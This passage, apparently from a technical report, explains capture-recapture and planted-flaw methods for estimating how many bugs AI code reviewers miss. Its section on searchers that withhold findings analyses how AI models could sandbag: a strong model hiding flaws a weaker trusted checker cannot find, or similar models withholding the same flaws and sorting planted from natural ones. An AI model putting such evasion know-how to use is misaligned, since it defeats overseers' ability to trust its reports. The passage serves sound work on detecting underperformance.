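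Two lists offer no way to check for any of this. In *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, a paper on counting cases of disease, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023) derive the estimate for any strength of dependence. Their ratio φ is the second source's chance of catching a case that the first caught, divided by its chance of catching one that the first missed, so φ is 1 when the sources are independent. For the company's two lists, their formula reduces to 30 + 20φ. If the second model is twice as likely to find a flaw that the first found as one that the first missed, the total is 70 rather than 50, and if it is three times as likely, the total is 90. All values of φ from one half upwards fit the two lists equally well. Lower values would put the total below the 40 flaws already found. In the example with easy and hard flaws, φ is about 4.6.

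### More runs and more lists

Adding lists makes some of these failures visible. In a 1978 monograph on wildlife populations, Otis and colleagues set out eight models, still in use, that differ in how the chance of capture varies. In the simplest, M0, every animal has the same chance of capture on every occasion. Mt lets that chance differ between occasions, as it would between a strong and a weak searcher. Mb lets it change once an animal has been caught, since some animals learn to avoid traps and others come back for the bait. Mh lets it differ between animals. The other four models combine these kinds of variation. A searcher that remembers what it reported last time produces the same pattern as Mb, even though flaws do not learn.

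M0 can fail badly even for repeated runs of one AI model. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on 20 open-source projects for *PROBE*, a benchmark for finding bugs in whole programs. The runs produced 7,472 distinct findings. Fitted to these data, M0 gives every finding a 35 percent chance of appearing in any one run and implies a total of 7,577, which would mean that the ten runs found nearly everything. But if M0 were right, the first five runs should have produced about 6,700 findings. They produced 5,689, and the next five added almost 1,800 new ones.

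An estimate from only two runs would have been even more misleading. An average run had about 2,640 findings, and another run repeated 57 percent of them. From these figures, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a total of about 4,600, far fewer than the ten runs reported together. Luna evidently reports some findings nearly every time and others very rarely. A model that allows for this, with a stable core of findings and an unlimited number of rare ones, fitted the data much better.

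For lists that come from different searchers, the usual tool is a log-linear model. With three lists there are eight possible patterns: a flaw can be on all three, on one of three pairs, on a single list, or on none. The model writes the logarithm of the expected number of flaws in each pattern as a sum of terms. There is one general term, one for each list, one for each pair of lists, and one for all three together. The pair terms allow for dependence, which two lists cannot do. But the model has eight terms and only seven patterns are visible, so one term has to go. By convention statisticians set the three-way term to zero. The number of flaws on none of the lists is then

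(A × B × C × ABC) ÷ (AB × AC × BC),

where A is the number of flaws on the first list only, AB the number on the first two lists but not the third, and so on.

Setting that term to zero means assuming that the first two lists are as closely linked among flaws on the third list as among flaws missing from it. In the example with easy and hard flaws, this assumption holds exactly if the third searcher is like the other two, and the formula correctly gives 36.5 missing flaws. But that result depends on the symmetry of the example's numbers. If each searcher has a 2 percent chance of finding a hard flaw instead of 10 percent, 47 flaws are missing from all three lists, but the formula gives 1.5.

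Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, stress that no data can test this assumption, since it concerns the one pattern that nobody observes. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) shows that this particular assumption is not required, because any linear equation relating the probability of the unobserved pattern to the probabilities of the observed ones is enough to produce an estimate. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that an analyst who cannot justify any such assumption for the data at hand should not publish an estimate.

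Analysts often fit several log-linear models, some of which also drop pair terms, and keep the one that fits best. There are eight conventional candidates with three lists and 113 with four. Zhang and colleagues object that the usual selection criteria, such as Akaike's, measure only how well a model fits the observed patterns. They reanalysed simulated data on 200,000 cases in which the first of three sources passed a fifth of its cases on to the third. The data were equally consistent with every total between 310,000 and 860,000, but no log-linear model gave a total in that range. None of the models could represent how the sources were actually linked. AI agents that share notes during a search could create the same kind of link.

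### What no amount of data can settle

Adding more lists may not reveal how capture probabilities vary, so it may still be impossible to calculate the total. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that two reasonable descriptions of the variation can predict the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Even a very large sample cannot show which description is right, so statisticians say that the total is not identifiable.

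Four equally good searchers might report 65 different flaws, with 28 on only one list, 18 on two, 12 on three and 7 on all four. At least two explanations could produce these counts. In the first, three quarters of the program's flaws have a 25 percent chance of appearing on any given list, and the rest have a 75 percent chance. The searchers have then found 76 percent of the flaws, and the total is 85. In the second, the chances vary continuously, following a particular beta distribution in which many flaws have a chance close to zero. The searchers have then found only 51 percent, and the total is 128. Scanning a program a hundred times larger would not show which explanation is right, because both predict exactly the same proportions, 28:18:12:7.

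Different estimates of the number of missed flaws can fit the same data even when no flaw is almost impossible to find. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with six occasions in which every animal has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at least once. The two accounts again predict identical observations, but for every 100 animals seen, one implies 22 unseen and the other 15.

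Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the problem disappears once the analyst commits to one family of distributions. If the population consists of a limited number of groups, each with its own capture probability, the total is identifiable with at least twice as many lists as groups. For beta distributions, three lists are enough. In a response printed with their paper, Link accepted the mathematics but called it "not very reassuring". The example with 65 flaws comes from that response and has four lists, enough for either family. The total is identifiable within each family, but the data cannot show which family is correct, and analysts generally choose one because it is convenient.

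Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, considered Link's conclusion overstated. Link had used only the proportions among the caught animals. Farcomeni and Tardella showed that if the analyst also uses the probability of catching that number of animals, different totals no longer give identical probabilities for all possible data. This result is formally correct but gives little practical help. As Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out, the analyst must then estimate two unknowns, the total and the chance of escaping every list, from a single number. If 100 items have been found, the most likely total on this basis is 100, with nothing missing, and larger totals are only gradually less likely. No estimate built this way is sure to approach the true total as data accumulate.

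Link advised identifying what makes some animals harder to catch and accounting for it. Engineers could similarly sort flaws by type and estimate each type separately. If they could tell easy flaws from hard ones in the earlier example, they would get 45 × 45/40.5, or 50, for the easy ones and 5 × 5/0.5, also 50, for the hard ones, which adds up to the correct total. But the expected overlap for hard flaws is only half a flaw, so about 60 percent of the time the two searchers would have no hard flaw in common. Sorting therefore removes the bias, but the estimate for the hard flaws still depends mostly on chance.

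### A minimum, and the chance that the next find is new

The lists do contain some information about what is missing. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, argued that Link had been too pessimistic, because the data can support a lower bound on the total even when they cannot identify it. The best-known bound is due to Anne Chao. Write f1 for the number of flaws that appear on exactly one list and f2 for the number on exactly two. With T lists and D different flaws found, the total is at least about

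D + (T − 1) × f1² ÷ (2T × f2).

The bound relies on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which links the expected numbers of flaws on no list, one list and two lists. It holds however capture probabilities vary between flaws, provided that the lists are independent for each flaw and the searchers are equally good. The bound equals the total if all flaws are equally easy to find, and is usually lower otherwise.

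For the program with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, two lists give a bound of 61, the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Three lists raise it to 68 and ten raise it to 100. With ten lists, all or nearly all searchers have reported each easy flaw, so only hard flaws contribute to f1 and f2, and those are all equally hard. For the 65 flaws on four lists, Chao's bound is 81. Mao describes how to calculate the highest bound that the data allow, which here is 85, the smaller of the two totals that cannot be told apart in Link's example.

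There is no corresponding upper bound, because any number of flaws could have capture probabilities so close to zero that they appear on none of the lists. If the lower bound is well above the number of flaws on the lists, engineers know that the search is unfinished, but a lower bound close to that number does not show that the search is complete.

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of items whose capture probability exceeds some threshold. In simulations, this gave much smaller errors than estimating the full total, even when the full total was the quantity of interest. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a version of Chao's bound to estimate how many useful fragments of prompt wording their search has not yet found. They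 caution that the estimate covers fragments their own sampling process has not yet drawn, but excludes those that no such process could ever find.

Another method, which I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next report will name a new flaw. Any existing report, had it come last, would have named a new flaw only if no other report named the same one. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of reports that meet this condition, which is f1 divided by the total number of reports. The method requires repeated sightings, because the estimate is always 100 percent for a single model's list that names each flaw once.

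*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to beta testing, where each report comes from a user who ran into a defect. The paper describes the result as an upper bound on the chance that the next user encounters an unknown defect. The estimate is too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3 percent, while the true chance averaged 27.7 percent. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53 percent of samples, so a developer with one set of reports can't treat it as a guaranteed upper bound.

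Many flaws can also remain unfound even when the chance of a new find is low. Three searchers of the program with easy and hard flaws would make about 150 reports, of which 13 or 14 would name a flaw that nobody else reported. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report names a new flaw is therefore 9 percent. About 7 percent of the reports from a fourth searcher of the same kind would be new, yet the first three would have missed more than a third of the flaws. The estimate is useful for deciding when to stop because it predicts what more searching of the same kind would find, but it does not measure how many flaws remain.

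### False reports and failed matches

Heterogeneity usually lowers the estimate, but errors in the lists usually raise it. If the engineers miss three of the 15 matches because the two models worded the same flaws differently, the overlap falls to 12 and the estimated total rises from 50 to 62.5. If the first model adds ten false reports that the second does not share, its list grows to 40 and the estimate rises to about 67. Treating two different flaws as the same one lowers the estimate.

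Matching records is difficult even when the items are animals. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* found evidence of mistaken identity in a study that identified black bears in Michigan by their DNA. For code, Paina and colleagues had a language model judge whether fixing one of two reported bugs would also fix the other. In each run of a test against 67 expert-confirmed matches, the model found 65 or 66 and added at most one false match. Errors that small would shift a two-list estimate by only a few percent.

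Gadrich and Katriel show that counts can be enough when reports are too vague to match. If two inspectors examine many items, such as files, the number of defects can be estimated from how strongly their counts rise and fall together from item to item. The method needs a lot of data. In a simulation with an average of ten defects per item and inspectors who detected 40 and 70 percent, the estimate of that average had a standard deviation of 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500. The method also assumes that defects fall on items at random at a constant average rate. Flaws in real code are likely to cluster in certain files, which would make the counts rise and fall together more strongly and the estimate too low.

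False reports are a greater danger for methods that rely on rare findings. The best fit to Luna's runs implied an unlimited supply of new findings, but a fixed program contains a finite number of bugs, so those findings cannot all be real. Paina and colleagues point out that if distinct findings keep growing without limit, false ones must eventually make up nearly all of them. Many false reports will appear on only one list and so add to f1, which Chao's formula squares. The estimate may then exceed the true total and no longer be a lower bound. Engineers can largely prevent this by discarding false reports before counting.

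### When searchers withhold what they find

Withholding by a searcher affects capture-recapture differently from planted flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and models A and B each find any given flaw with 80 percent probability, independently of each other. If both report everything they find, each reports 80 flaws, the overlap is 64, and the estimate is 80 × 80/64, or 100. The table shows what happens when one or both withhold flaws.

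| | A reports | B reports | Overlap | Estimated total | A's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 | 80% |
| A drops a random 20 of its finds | 60 | 80 | 48 | 100 | 60% |
| Each drops a random quarter of its finds | 60 | 60 | 36 | 100 | 60% |
| Both keep back the same 25 flaws | 60 | 60 | 48 | 75 | 80% |

When A drops 20 finds at random, its list and the overlap shrink by the same proportion, so the estimated total stays at 100. But A now reports only 48 of the 80 flaws on B's list. If the engineers have good reason to expect a recall of 80 percent from A, a result that low would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. As with planted flaws, they still cannot tell why A fell short. The expected recall must also apply to the flaws on B's list, because if B mostly finds easy flaws, A's recall on them will be higher than its recall overall.

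The estimated total also stays accurate if both models withhold flaws, as long as each chooses independently and at random which ones to leave out. The engineers would learn that both models have a recall of 60 percent and that about 16 flaws are on neither list.

The method can also catch one model selectively withholding flaws, which a test with planted flaws may miss. If A reports everything except flaws in the encryption code, and B reports those as usual, the engineers will see that A's list lacks the encryption flaws on B's. They don't have to guess in advance which kind of flaw A would conceal, or create imitations of it to plant.

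This protection covers only the flaws that B is able to find. Suppose A is a strong model that finds 80 percent of all 100 flaws, and B is a weaker, trusted model that finds 80 percent of the 60 easier ones and none of the other 40. If A is honest, it reports 80 flaws, B reports 48, the overlap is about 38, and the estimate is 100. The estimate is correct even though B cannot find 40 of the flaws, because A is equally likely to report every flaw. If A instead behaves like the code scanner that worried Finke and colleagues and withholds whatever B could not have found, it reports 48 flaws, the overlap does not change, and the estimate falls to 60. A still appears to have a recall of 80 percent, and the lists show no sign of the other 40 flaws.

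The same thing happens when every searcher withholds the same flaws, as in the last row of the table. The 25 withheld flaws have a capture probability of zero on every list, so the estimate excludes them and both models look as capable as they really are. More lists from searchers that follow the same rule would only narrow the interval around 75. Chao's bound remains valid but covers only the flaws that at least one searcher was willing to report, and the Good-Turing estimate would correctly predict that more searching of this kind would find little new.

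This can happen without the models communicating. Copies of one model may withhold the same flaws for the same reason, and models from different developers might do so if their training was similar. Models that unintentionally miss the same flaws would produce the same lists. A second searcher is therefore more useful the more it differs from the first in both what it can find and what it might withhold. If the engineers can obtain only similar models, planting flaws of the withheld kind could still reveal the gap, provided that the models do not recognise them as planted.

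## Experiments on whether planted flaws behave like natural ones

Planted flaws can stand in for natural ones only if a searcher finds both kinds about equally often. Most experiments on this come from software testing, where researchers use artificial faults to judge test suites, the automatic checks that developers run on a program. A test suite cannot recognise a planted fault or deliberately leave it unreported, so if it catches planted faults more often than natural ones, the cause must be the faults themselves or their location.

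### How mutation testing works

The usual artificial fault is a mutant, a copy of a program with one small change made by rule. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out the idea in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A tool applies a set of rules, called mutation operators, to a working program. One operator might replace "less than" with "greater than", while another might delete a statement or change a constant. Each change produces a separate mutant, and the tool runs the test suite on every one. The suite kills a mutant if any test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, which is the test suite's recall on planted flaws.

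*Lecture 2*, from a course that covers mutation testing, uses a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning a if a is less than b, and b otherwise. One mutant checks whether a is greater than b instead, and another always returns b. A test with a = 1 and b = 2 expects 1, but both mutants return 2, so the test kills both. A test with a = 2 and b = 1 kills only the first mutant, because the second returns b, which is the correct answer. A third mutant checks whether a is less than or equal to b. No test can kill it, because it returns a instead of b only when the two are equal.

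Testers call this third kind of mutant "equivalent." No automatic method can identify all equivalent mutants, so some usually remain in the count and lower the score. Likewise, if the answer key for a search task contains a harmless planted change, the engineers will record a miss each time an honest model rightly ignores it.

DeMillo and colleagues relied on two hypotheses to connect mutants with real faults. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) explains the first, the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The second, the coupling hypothesis, holds that tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will also detect the complex ones. Both hypotheses concern tests that run the code, so neither implies that someone reading it will find mutants and real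 faults equally often.

### Test suites on real and artificial faults

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared detection rates for mutants and real faults. Their main program, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had nearly 6,000 lines of code and 38 real faults found during testing and use. They generated more than 11,000 mutants and ran every tenth one. They then drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and recorded the share of mutants and of real faults that each suite caught. The median was 75 percent for mutants and 76 percent for real faults. With rates that close, the seeding formula would have worked well on Space for a typical test suite.

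The result comes from a single program. Andrews and colleagues also excluded all mutants that none of the 13,585 available tests could kill, treating them as equivalent to the original program. Some of those mutants may have been genuine faults that the tests were too weak to expose.

The results differed for seven smaller programs, whose faults were planted by hand by ten people who tried to make them realistic. The test suites caught fewer of these faults than of the mutants, by 22 percentage points on average. Much of this gap may come from how the original researchers chose the faults. They discarded about 38 percent of the candidates because at least 350 tests detected them, and another 18 percent because they were too hard to detect. The gap therefore shows that the detection rate can depend strongly on which planted flaws an experimenter keeps, not that people naturally plant difficult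 ones.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested whether real faults are coupled to mutants, which are small faults planted in the code. They used 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared test suites that differed only by the one test that exposed it. The suite with that test also detected more mutants for 73 percent of the faults, as coupling would predict.

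Just and colleagues inspected the remaining 95 faults by hand. A stronger version of an existing operator would have produced a suitable mutant for 25 of them, and seven needed a new operator. For example, one programmer had looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and common operators do not swap one library function for a similar one. For the other 63 faults, about 18 percent of the total, no obvious operator would work. Even where mutants and real faults were coupled, the link could be weak. Among extra tests that reached no new code, 40 percent killed no additional mutants and another 45 percent killed only one to three.

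Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect real faults, even when the suites covered the same code. Mike Papadakis and colleagues disputed the importance of this correlation in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). Larger suites catch more faults of every kind, and controlling for suite size left only a weak correlation. Still, among suites of equal size, those with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than randomly chosen ones.

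These results conflict less than they appear to, because a correlation and a detection rate measure different things. Suppose three test suites kill 50, 70 and 90 percent of the mutants in a program and catch 20, 28 and 36 percent of its real faults. The two rates are perfectly correlated, so a developer who chose the suite with the highest mutation score would choose the best one. But the seeding formula would estimate the number of real faults at 40 percent of the true figure for all three suites. The formula is accurate only if planted and real faults are detected at equal rates, and of these studies only the one by Andrews and colleagues tested for that. A correlation is more useful in a test for underperformance, since it suggests that a searcher whose recall on planted flaws has dropped is probably missing more natural flaws too.

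### Fuzzers and the location of a flaw

A fuzzer is a program that runs another program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. It has to find inputs that trigger a flaw, so it resembles an AI searcher more closely than a fixed test suite does.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs contained synthetic bugs inserted by a tool and 50 organic bugs already listed in a public register of vulnerabilities. The fuzzers found synthetic bugs but none of the organic ones. Bundt and colleagues suggest this may be because the two kinds of bug sat in very different places relative to the main path that fuzzers follow through a program. Newer insertion tools had made synthetic bugs harder to find, but still significantly easier than organic ones.

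The seeding formula fails here because its estimate is zero whenever a searcher finds no natural flaws, regardless of how many planted flaws it finds.

Planted bugs can also be misleading about which searcher is better. *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021) compared a standard fuzzer, AFL, with a more elaborate one called QSYM. QSYM detected 82 times as many synthetic bugs as AFL in a widely used collection, but only 26 percent of the real bugs in a test suite from Google. This is probably because the synthetic bugs in that collection are triggered only when part of the input matches a particular value, which QSYM is designed to work out.

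*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) judges fuzzers by the mutants they detect, and gives a more limited justification for doing so. A searcher that fails to detect mutants should be expected to miss real bugs too. This holds even if mutants are easier to detect than real bugs, but in that case success on mutants gives little assurance about real bugs.

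The difference between test suites and searchers explains some of the disagreement in this literature. The tests for Space came from a pool that researchers had built to cover the program's code thoroughly, so they reached both mutants and real faults. A flaw's location strongly affects whether a fuzzer finds it. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, a 2018 study of test ordering, raises the possibility that mutants are spread more evenly through a program than real faults. A flaw's appearance also affects whether it is found when the searcher reads the code.

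### AI reviewers on the same designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests how well language models review short hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The model reads a specification and one module, then judges whether the module is correct or buggy without running it. For 42 of the designs, the benchmark has both a module with a real bug and a mutant, which has a planted bug, so the two kinds of bug can be compared on the same design.

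Twelve models each judged all 42 pairs, giving 504 judgments of real bugs and 504 of mutants. They accepted real bugs as correct code 28 times and mutants only nine times. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, missed nine real bugs and four mutants, but the gap is proportionally wider without it, at 19 to 5. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because a mutant usually changes a single visible symbol, whereas the real bugs are part of code that a model generated to look right.

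These results have three limitations. The twelve models judged the same 42 modules, so a few difficult modules could account for many of the misses. The better models missed very few bugs of either kind (Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one real bug and no mutants), so there is almost nothing to compare for any one of them. The real bugs in these designs come from another language model's failed attempts to write the modules, not from human engineers.

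Judging whether one module is buggy is also easier than listing flaws. On the full benchmark of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 rejected 59 percent of the correct modules, and a reviewer that rejects most code will miss few bugs of any kind. Mahmud had other models examine the reasons behind every correct rejection, with a human check. Overall, 94 percent of these rejections named the actual defect. But Llama called 74 percent of the buggy modules buggy and correctly explained only 41 percent. Since a search task gives credit only for flaws that the searcher identifies, Llama's recall on such a task would have been much lower than its verdicts suggest.

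The threefold gap in miss rates has a small effect on the estimated total number of flaws but a large effect on the estimated number missed. The models' recall was 98.2 percent on mutants and 94.4 percent on real bugs, where they caught 476 of 504 judgments. If engineers treated the mutants as planted flaws and the real-bug judgments as natural ones, the formula would give a total of 476 × 504/495, or about 485 natural flaws, which is only 4 percent too low. But the engineers would conclude that the models had missed about nine real bugs, when they had missed 28.

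The error grows as recall falls. The table shows a program with 100 natural flaws and a searcher that misses natural flaws three times as often as planted ones.

| Recall on planted flaws | Recall on natural flaws | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94% | 96 | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 70% | 78 | 8 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The ratio may well differ on harder material, so the lower rows are illustrations rather than predictions. They show that a searcher could find 80 percent of planted flaws and still miss most of the natural ones.

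RTLReviewBench also shows that supposed real bugs, like mutants, can be equivalent to the correct code. In six of the original 120 pairs, the supposedly buggy module worked the same way as the correct one and failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing. These six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses before Mahmud removed them. Anyone who judged the models' effort by the original answer key would have seen a serious shortfall, although the models were right about these pairs.

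### Whether people can tell planted bugs from real ones

A flaw that is easy to find because it is a single odd symbol may also be easy to recognise as artificial. *SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gets bugs from a language model without asking it to write any. It removes the body of a function or the methods of a class from a working Python program, leaves the names and documentation in place, and has the model rewrite the missing code. It keeps each new version that fails at least one of the program's existing tests. In one case the model left out the code that handled invalid input, a mistake human programmers also make. This process produced 9,459 faulty versions of seven projects.

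Eleven people with Python experience then tried to tell these bugs from real ones, using a pool of 200 of each. For each bug, they saw the faulty code, the fix, the error log and a short description, and labelled the bug real or synthetic. Of their 377 answers, 55 percent were correct (95 percent interval about 50 to 60 percent), so they did little or no better than guessing. They tended to answer "real", so they correctly labelled 65 percent of the real bugs but only 45 percent of the synthetic ones.

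A model that distinguished planted flaws from natural ones as poorly as these participants did could hardly withhold natural flaws without also withholding planted ones. Suppose a model finds 80 percent of each kind and leaves out every flaw it takes for natural. With the participants' accuracy, it would report 36 percent of the planted flaws and 28 percent of the natural ones, and a test for a shortfall in planted flaws would easily detect the withholding. With 95 percent accuracy, it would report 76 percent of the planted flaws and only 4 percent of the natural ones, and engineers who expected it to report 80 percent of the planted flaws would probably not notice a problem.

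An AI model may sort better than eleven people, since it has read far more code. Engineers can give the same task to the model being tested, but they cannot fully trust the result, because a model that intends to withhold findings also has a reason to sort badly.

The method that made the bugs convincing to people would also make them easy to find. Every SWE-Synth bug breaks at least one existing test, and half break eight or more, whereas natural flaws in released software have usually passed all the tests. A model that can run the test suite would quickly locate the planted bugs, so engineers would have to remove the tests that expose them. They could also write extra private tests and select rewritten functions that pass the public tests but fail the private ones.

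### Recall can fall as flaws are added

So far the comparison has been between one planted flaw and one natural flaw. Planting also increases the number of flaws in the material, which can affect how many the searcher reports.

In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues used a language model to insert one, three, five or nine security flaws of different types into long source files. They then asked five models, already dated when the paper appeared, to name every type of flaw in each file. The table gives the recall of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini on C files, and of Llama on Python files.

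| Flaws per file | Llama, C | GPT-4o-mini, C | Llama, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 90% | 51% |
| 3 | 62% | 53% | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 40% | 51% |
| 9 | 46% | 30% | 59% |

When a C file had nine flaws, Llama named about four. Recall also fell steeply in C++ and JavaScript. Python was mostly an exception, because recall started low, dipped at three flaws and then recovered.

The size of the fall is uncertain. The model that inserted the flaws had to add all nine at once, and if it sometimes added fewer, the reviewers would appear to have missed flaws that were never inserted. The published figures also probably contain at least one error, since the results for the model Mistral in Python are identical to its results in C.

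Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, ran a smaller experiment with a more reliable answer key. It used logs of AI agents trading or using software tools under stated rules. Each of the 100 cases had three versions, with zero, one and two violations, and a separate program confirmed that each version broke exactly the intended rules. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5, reviewed the logs. Their instructions said that there might be zero, one or several defects and asked for a finding on each broken rule.

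Adding a second violation made the models less likely to report the first in five of six combinations of model and material. The median drop was 27 percentage points. The largest drop was in GLM-5's recall, which fell from 100 to 47.5 percent. In the sixth combination, DeepSeek's recall rose slightly. Three of the drops were still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment used only one pair of violations, so other pairs might interact less.

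Xue's earlier version of the experiment shows that a model can leave out a violation it is able to detect. When the logs contained two violations, DeepSeek reported the one of interest 30 percent of the time and GLM-5 32 percent. Naming the relevant rule in the instructions raised these figures to 83 and 93 percent. The original instructions specified that exactly one record or step was defective, which gave the models an innocent reason to stop after one finding. An overseer who saw only the increase might suspect that the models had been holding back.

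Planting can therefore reduce recall on the natural flaws that the engineers care about. In the figures above, Llama's recall is 94 percent on C files with one flaw and 62 percent on those with three, and planting two flaws in a file with one natural flaw brings its total to three. If recall falls equally on planted and natural flaws, the estimate of the total can stay accurate, but the model finds fewer natural flaws.

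A change in the number of flaws per file can also cause a false alarm. Suppose engineers measure a model's recall on files with one flaw each, get 94 percent, and set an alarm to sound if the model reports 16 or fewer of 20 planted flaws. An honest model with that recall would trigger the alarm about 3 percent of the time. If the files in the real scan contain three flaws each and the model's recall drops to 62 percent, the alarm will sound about 98 percent of the time, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

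Engineers can reduce both problems by planting at most one flaw per file and by measuring the expected recall on files with about the same density of flaws as those in the scan. They can also have the model search the same code several times with planted flaws and several times without them. If it consistently reports fewer natural flaws when planted ones are present, the planted flaws are crowding them out.

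### Making planted flaws more realistic

Engineers can plant real flaws by undoing past bug fixes. Just and colleagues did this for their 357 faults. They searched the projects' histories for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, separated each fix from unrelated edits, and applied it in reverse to the corrected program. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) also published *Defects4J*, a database of real faults, because researchers so often used mutants or hand-planted faults instead. Engineers can easily remove a flaw planted this way by reapplying the fix, and it avoids the telltale pattern of one-line insertions.

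Reverting fixes takes considerable work. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidates and could use fewer than a third, because the others would not compile, could not be reproduced with a test or could not be separated from other changes. Deep learning faults are also hard to reproduce. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce those in existing collections that succeeded for only 52 percent. A public fix may also be in the model's training data, so fixes from private projects, or fixes more recent than the model's training, are safer.

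Engineers can also train a model to imitate real bugs. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that standard mutation operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few errors in algorithms. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) trained two code-writing models on 5,007 bugs that had escaped testing in Python projects. They then had the models insert faults into OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, and compared the effects with those of faults inserted by a rule-based tool.

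All three methods produced a fault in the same 37 functions. The rule-based faults caused a visible failure in 19 of them, and the two models' faults did so in 18 and 22. But many of the models' faults were more conspicuous. In the 20 functions belonging to the computing service, the two models' faults crashed the service at start-up six and five times, while the rule-based faults did so once. The rule-based faults caused seven silent failures, in which an operation reports success but leaves something unusable, while the models' faults caused two and four. A fault that stops a service from starting is a poor substitute for one that has survived years of review. Training a model on real bugs evidently does not ensure that the bugs it produces will be equally subtle.

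Researchers can also accept artificial flaws but select them by difficulty. Andrews and colleagues suggest discarding mutants that many tests kill. Other researchers can apply this rule in exactly the same way, unlike a person's sense of what looks realistic. For AI reviewers, engineers could gauge difficulty by first trying the planted flaws on several models. In RTLReviewBench, none of the 12 models missed any of the 11 mutants in which a logical operator had changed. Another 10 mutants swapped the two outcomes of a conditional choice, and the models missed these in 6 of 120 judgments, or 5 percent. A set of only the second type would have produced a miss rate close to the models' 5.6 percent on real bugs.

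That match might not hold for another searcher, since a flaw that is hard for one can be easy for another, as happened with AFL and QSYM. Engineers can also measure the difficulty of natural flaws only after somebody has found them, so the measurements are biased towards flaws that people can find. Reverted fixes have the same bias. Engineers can reduce this bias by reverting fixes for flaws that went unnoticed for many years, because those flaws escaped repeated searches.

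## Trials of capture-recapture where the true number was known

Researchers can test capture-recapture by putting old flaws back into a document, so that they know how many it contains. Several people search the document separately, and the researchers use the overlap between their lists to estimate the total, then compare the estimate with the true number. Most of these trials come from software inspection, in which reviewers list the flaws in a specification, design or program.

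### Review meetings at Bell Labs

At AT&T's Bell Labs, reviewers read a software design separately before meeting to discuss it. In the early 1990s, Stephen Eick and colleagues treated each reviewer's list of flaws as a catch and applied a version of the Lincoln-Petersen method that works for more than two lists. Their data covered 13 reviews, most of which found between 20 and 50 flaws.

Bell Labs had until then relied on quotas. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) describes how each reviewer had to find between a fixed minimum and maximum number of flaws per page. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) points out that such limits tempt reviewers to find a passing number of flaws and stop, whatever the quality of the document. Estimates based on the overlap between reviewers' findings are less affected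 by this kind of withheld effort, because flaws left out independently and at random hardly change the estimated total.

Nobody knew how many flaws the Bell Labs designs contained, so Eick's team could only ask the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible. The reviewers thought they did, but this is weak support because they did not know about the flaws that all of them had missed.

Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, used simulated reviews instead, in which they could set how hard each flaw was to find and how skilled each reviewer was. They compared two estimators. One was Eick's, based on the model Mt, which lets reviewers differ but treats all flaws as equally easy to find. The other was the jackknife, based on Mh, which lets flaws differ. The jackknife works out how many flaws the combined list would lose, on average,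 if one reviewer dropped out, and adds that number once for each of the other reviewers. With T lists, D different flaws found and f1 flaws on exactly one list, its simplest form is

D + (T − 1) × f1 ÷ T.

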